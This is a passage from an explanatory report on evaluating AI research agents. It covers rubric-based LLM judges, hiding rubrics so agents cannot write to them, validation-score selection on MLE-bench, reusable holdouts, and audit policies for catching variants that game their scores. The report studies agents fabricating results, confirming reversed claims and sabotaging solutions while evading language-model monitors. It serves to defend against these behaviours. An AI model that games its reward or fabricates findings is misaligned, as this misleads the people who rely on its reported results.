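| Two rankings by the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
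| Two rankings by the simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and experts | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge's repeated verdicts match each other much more often than they match the experts' verdicts, as would happen if it consistently favored qualities that the experts don't. The experts also disagree with each other, which explains part of the gap. The researchers chose tasks on which their two judges disagreed, so agreement with experts may be higher on ordinary tasks. When the two judges ordered a pair differently, experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly more than half (*p* = 0.109). The rubrics clearly make the judge more repeatable, but the evidence that they bring it closer to human opinion is weak.

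### Protection against gaming

Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday so that it couldn't write for particular criteria. They also hid the original figure from the model that wrote the rubrics, to keep it from concentrating on details such as axis ranges. They warned Faraday in its instructions that fabricated results would score zero. Under the averaging rule, however, a judge that noticed a fabrication but lowered only the integrity score would reduce the reward by at most 0.2. To bring the reward to zero, it would have to lower the other scores too, as a careful judge presumably would.

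A judge with access to the work behind a paper can assess more than the paper's polish. In the log-audit experiment by Luo and colleagues, a language model caught many more problems when it had logs and code as well as the paper. An attempt to improve Codex's prompt also suggests that Faraday's judge rewarded honesty. Over 24 generations, Claude Opus 4.8 read the judge's feedback and rewrote the instructions to raise the score. The final version says that an honest miss "scores far better than a manufactured match". The new prompt hardly improved Codex's results, but Claude had concluded that faking was a bad way to raise the score. Even with access, the judge can rerun only parts of an hour's work in its ten minutes.

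The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Faraday did better on effort, support for the claim and resemblance to the figure, and about as well as Claude on faithfulness and integrity. The researchers also read the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. In one attempt to replicate a result from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Faraday ran an evolutionary search, while the competing agent hand-coded the agent that the search was supposed to discover. These examples show that the judge can give higher scores to more rigorous work, but they come from the cases most favorable to Faraday.

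These scores come from the same kind of judge that trained Faraday, so they can't show whether quality rose as fast as the ratings did. Human experts put Faraday ahead of both rivals in 29 of 41 blind rankings (71%), compared with a third by chance. But the team used only those of Faraday's attempts that the judge had scored at least 0.2 above both rivals. The result shows that experts usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead. Falck and colleagues say that it doesn't show an overall preference for Faraday.

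A better test would have experts rank attempts from different stages of training on randomly chosen tasks. If the judge's scores kept rising after experts stopped ranking later attempts above earlier ones, Faraday would probably be learning what the judge scores highly rather than how to do better research. The first group of experts already ranked attempts from four stages of training, so their rankings could give a preliminary answer, but they cover only ten tasks.

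### Replicating claims that may be false

The team also had Claude Opus 4.8 write two versions of each of ten papers. One version kept the claim but changed the data or setting, and the other changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For example, one paper showed that a correction step in Adam, a common training algorithm, prevents instability. In the changed version, the step was unnecessary. Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks, and Falck and colleagues suggest that in a weak sense it also "innovates better".

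The reversed claims make that score hard to interpret. If the original paper was right, an honestly run experiment should contradict the rewritten version. An agent could earn a good score by reporting the contradiction, which the published sample rubrics allow, or by adjusting the experiment until it supported the false claim. Unlike the average score, a count of how often each agent confirmed a reversed claim would estimate its false-positive rate. The researchers acknowledge that they never validated the judge on rewritten papers.

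Ordinary papers raise the same problem when their findings are false. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided it by choosing well-known, highly cited work. They estimate that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, and they expect some of those results not to replicate. A judge that rewarded resemblance to the published figure would then train agents to confirm false findings, as careless labs did in the 2016 model when replications earned points whatever the result. The researchers write that training on such papers would require judges that detect when a result doesn't replicate and agents that report it honestly.

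## Choosing by validation score on MLE-bench, and better rules for what to keep

A program can score a model's taxi fare predictions without a judge, but the score depends on a limited sample of trips, and the model may do worse on another sample. MLE-bench tests research agents on problems of this kind, taken from 75 past competitions on the website Kaggle. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark splits each competition's training data into new training and private test sets, then compares the agent's test score with the human leaderboard. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a study led by Meta, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much lower agents score because of how they choose which solution to submit.

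### How the agents search and choose

Each agent builds a graph of candidate programs. At every step it picks one or two programs, and a language model repairs, improves or combines their code. New programs inherit most of their code from the ones picked, so this is selection with heredity inside a single run.

The fitness measure is a validation score from five-fold cross-validation. Each candidate program divides its training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has served as the test, and averages the results. Each candidate contains its own code for this, so two candidates may calculate their scores slightly differently.

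Toledo and colleagues compared three ways of picking the next program to work on. Greedy search always picks the one with the highest validation score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) sometimes tries less explored branches, and evolutionary search keeps a population and replaces its weakest members. When time runs out, after 24 hours in the main experiments, all three submit the program with the highest validation score. On a subset of 22 mostly easier competitions, the best agent using the model DeepSeek R1 won a medal in about 47% of attempts.

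### How much the choice costs

The researchers then let the agents use the private test scores, which no real competitor could see. In one condition, the agents used these scores for both the search and the final choice. In another, they used validation scores for the search, as usual, and test scores only for the final choice.

| Agent | Gain in medal rate when test scores guide search and final choice | Share of that gain from the final choice alone |
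|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 9.4 points | All |
| Evolutionary | 12.4 points | All |
| Greedy | 15 points | More than 60% |
| Greedy, with the older AIDE agent's prompts | 16.6 points | More than 60% |

Changing only which program the agents submitted raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often found a program that would have won a medal and then submitted a different one.

Some of that gain is luck, because an oracle that picks by test score also favors candidates that happened to do well on the test data, as in the earlier example of 30 equally accurate models. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper estimate of what a better selection rule could recover.

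The gap widened when Toledo and colleagues extended the runs to 90 hours, as validation scores kept rising while medal rates eventually fell. The greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53%, and the MCTS agent's began to fall after about 50 hours.

### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Much of the same team later built an agent that doesn't score itself, described in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The system splits the labeled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80%. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10%, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The last 10% is used only after the search ends, to choose which candidate to submit.

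The table shows the average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human competitors that the agent beat, on 30 competitions.

| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden and done outside the agent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Done by the agent itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the article's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. With the new scoring, an oracle would have gained only about 4 more points at 24 hours. That gain isn't directly comparable to the 9 to 13 points in the 2025 study, which measured medals won by weaker agents on other tasks.

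Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier agents had suffered mostly from noisy scoring rather than from memorizing their validation data. Choosing the final program on the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%, which would be surprising if the search had adapted to quirks of the first set. The 3-hour figures also support this conclusion, because self-scoring had already lowered performance by 16.5 points before the agent had much time to overfit its validation data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of hiding the labels from that of fixing the split.

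A third study suggests that consistent validation matters a good deal. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) let agents report their own validation scores. Among the pooled results of many independent sessions, the program with the best reported score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the one with the best test score. When one agent worked in a single long session, the gap was only 1.9 points, presumably because the agent reused the same validation code throughout.

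Running more agents made it harder to choose the final submission. On a set of 14 competitions, a single session won medals in 55.7% of attempts and would have won them in 60.4% with a perfect final choice. Three parallel agents that could message each other won medals in 33.3% of attempts, although they had found medal-winning programs in 53.0%. The confidence intervals are wide, but much of the team's failure came from choosing the wrong program, and a developer who saw only the 33.3% figure might conclude that the team was bad at research.

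### How held-out data wear out

Each time a developer consults a test set and acts on the answer, the next model depends a little on those particular examples.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were decided by coin flips, so that no method can do better than 50% on new questions. A developer submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns each score. The best will score about 54%. The developer can get a higher score by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The vote will score about 60%, or about 71% with 500 sets, but its accuracy on new questions will still be 50%.

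A loop that keeps high scorers and combines their code does something similar to such an attack, even if nobody planned it. The risk is greatest when agents can query the scorer as often as they like. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, NatureBench, a benchmark based on recent scientific papers, allows this and reports the best score from the whole run.

Two methods from 2015 keep held-out data reliable for longer by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues describe the theory of a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The returned scores stay within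 a set error of the true scores with high probability, however the analyst chooses which models to test. This guarantee holds until the algorithm has returned a fixed number of noisy scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method for running competition leaderboards. It shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the coin-flip example, suppose the first set of guesses scores 50% and the margin is 3 points. The other 99 sets will usually produce one new score, so the developer can't tell which of the rest to reverse. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the score of the team's truly best submission, even if every submission depends on all the earlier answers.

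The guarantee needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of examples required at roughly

*M* / *ε*³,

where *M* is the number of accounts a participant holds and *ε* is the allowed error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For one account, this gives 8,000 examples for an error of 5 percentage points and a million for an error of 1 point. Opening ten accounts multiplies the requirement by ten. In a development loop, giving every variant its own record of its best score would be like opening a new account each time, so all the variants should share one record.

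These are worst-case figures. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that an ordinary search can do much less damage, though they don't rule out that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power. Neither method can detect a habit that raises the score on every sample from the same source.

### Four rules for what to keep

| Rule | What it removes | What it misses | Where the support comes from |
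|---|---|---|---|
| Score variants on fresh held-out tasks | Fit to particular tasks, and luck in the first score | Habits that raise scores on any task | Agents, mostly indirectly |
| Repeat runs with new seeds | Luck in a single run | Errors that recur in every run | Agents |
| Choose at random among variants that pass a rigor threshold | The reward for raising the score above what rigor requires | Faults the threshold doesn't measure | A model of human labs |
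| Audit at random and disqualify | Faults visible in logs and code | Faults auditors overlook, and variants they never reach | Agents for detection, a model of human labs for the effect on selection |

**Fresh tasks** test more than fresh data do. An agent may have learned to handle photographs of plants but no other kind of image, and new photographs of plants would not reveal this. The closest evidence for agents comes from the self-editing programs of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, where rescoring old programs with current tests prevented most of the unsafe selections. AIDE² also selected on private scores, but it used the same private tasks at every step, so they became less fresh during the run. Each fresh task can be used only once, so the supply runs out, and old Kaggle competitions may already be in a language model's training data.

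Benchmark results often rest on too few **repeated runs**. In a test by Toledo and colleagues, an agent won medals in 55.0% of attempts on the easier competitions, with a standard error of 1.5 points from 20 runs per task. With three runs, the standard error would be about 3.9 points, and the 95% interval for the difference between two such agents would be about ±11 points. The study's headline improvement, from 39.6% to 47.7%, is smaller than that margin. Brilliantov and colleagues note that published results on MLE-bench rarely use more than three runs, because three 24-hour runs on all 75 tasks take thousands of hours of processor time.

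A developer can save money by rerunning only the top few variants, as long as the new scores replace the old, inflated ones. Rerunning doesn't catch errors that recur in every run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug in evaluation code that gave a perfect validation score however the data were split, and a candidate with that bug would win every rerun too.

### Random choice above a threshold

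The case for choosing at random comes from the funding lotteries that Smaldino and colleagues simulated for human labs. For AI agents, Toledo and colleagues compared a few programs picked at random from a search with the same number picked by validation score. They found that the validation score helped predict which programs did best on the test, so choosing at random gives up some performance. Their random picks did not have to pass a rigor check, and the study did not measure rigor, so it can't show whether a lottery would protect rigor.

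The earlier example of 100 variants helps show what a lottery would add. Each variant's score combines quality, a score-inflating habit and luck. Suppose a check removes the 50 variants in which the habit is strongest.

| Rule | Quality of the chosen variant | Its level of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, no check | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Highest score among those that pass | about 1.45 | about −0.3 |
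| Random choice among those that pass | 0 | −0.8 |

Zero is the average of all 100 variants. Most of the benefit here comes from the check, and choosing by lottery loses the gain in quality. That loss would be worth accepting if there were a second habit that the check couldn't detect, because choosing by score, unlike the lottery, would favor that habit. The loss may also be smaller when a capable language model edits the variants, as the neutral runs in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues tentatively suggest.

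### Audits have to reach the winners

In the simulation by Barnett and colleagues, random audits worked by making labs more careful, not by closing bad ones. Auditing one scaffold doesn't improve a related one unless the editor reads the auditor's report and changes the code. Audits in a development loop therefore have to work mostly by disqualifying bad scaffolds.

Suppose a loop produces 100 variants and keeps the one with the highest score. Five of them game the score and rank above all the honest ones. If a variant games the score, an auditor who reads its logs and code detects this 80% of the time. The auditor never rejects an honest variant.

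| Audit policy | Average number of audits | Chance that the loop keeps a gaming variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Ten variants chosen at random | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| All 100 variants | 100 | 67% |
| The highest scorer, then the next, until one passes | 3.7 | 67% |
| The same, but a variant must pass two independent audits | 7.2 | 18% |

Ten random audits give almost no protection, because each gaming variant has an 8% chance of disqualification and the loop keeps an honest variant only if all five are caught. Auditing from the highest score down protects as well as auditing every variant, with less than a twentieth of the work. Even then, the loop keeps a gaming variant if the audits miss just one, which happens two times out of three at a detection rate that sounds high.

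A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed, and two copies of the same language model will probably overlook the same faults. Detection may also get harder under pressure. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites work by Ward and colleagues in which agents steered to sabotage their solutions evaded language-model monitors. It also mentions MLE-STAR, a system that automatically checks for data leakage, a narrow audit of a solution's code. Such checks can be quick enough to run on every candidate, with slower audits reserved for those near the top.

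False alarms do less harm here than they would in a university. When given logs and code, the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. At that rate, a loop would have to try 1.4 sound variants on average before one passed, and would lose only the small difference in quality between the rejected variant and the one it kept.

If an audit finds that a variant gamed its score, the developer has to disqualify it, because a variant that gains 30 points by gaming and loses 10 as a penalty still comes out ahead. If auditors discover the gaming late, the developer also has to remove or recheck the variant's descendants, which may have inherited the same code. In a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where many variants can become parents, auditors need to examine each variant before it is used as a parent.

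Random audits can still estimate how common gaming is among all the variants. If auditors detect 80% of gaming cases and find four in 20 random audits, about a quarter of the variants are gaming the score. With that many, the developer would do better to repair the score than to keep disqualifying the variants that exploit it.
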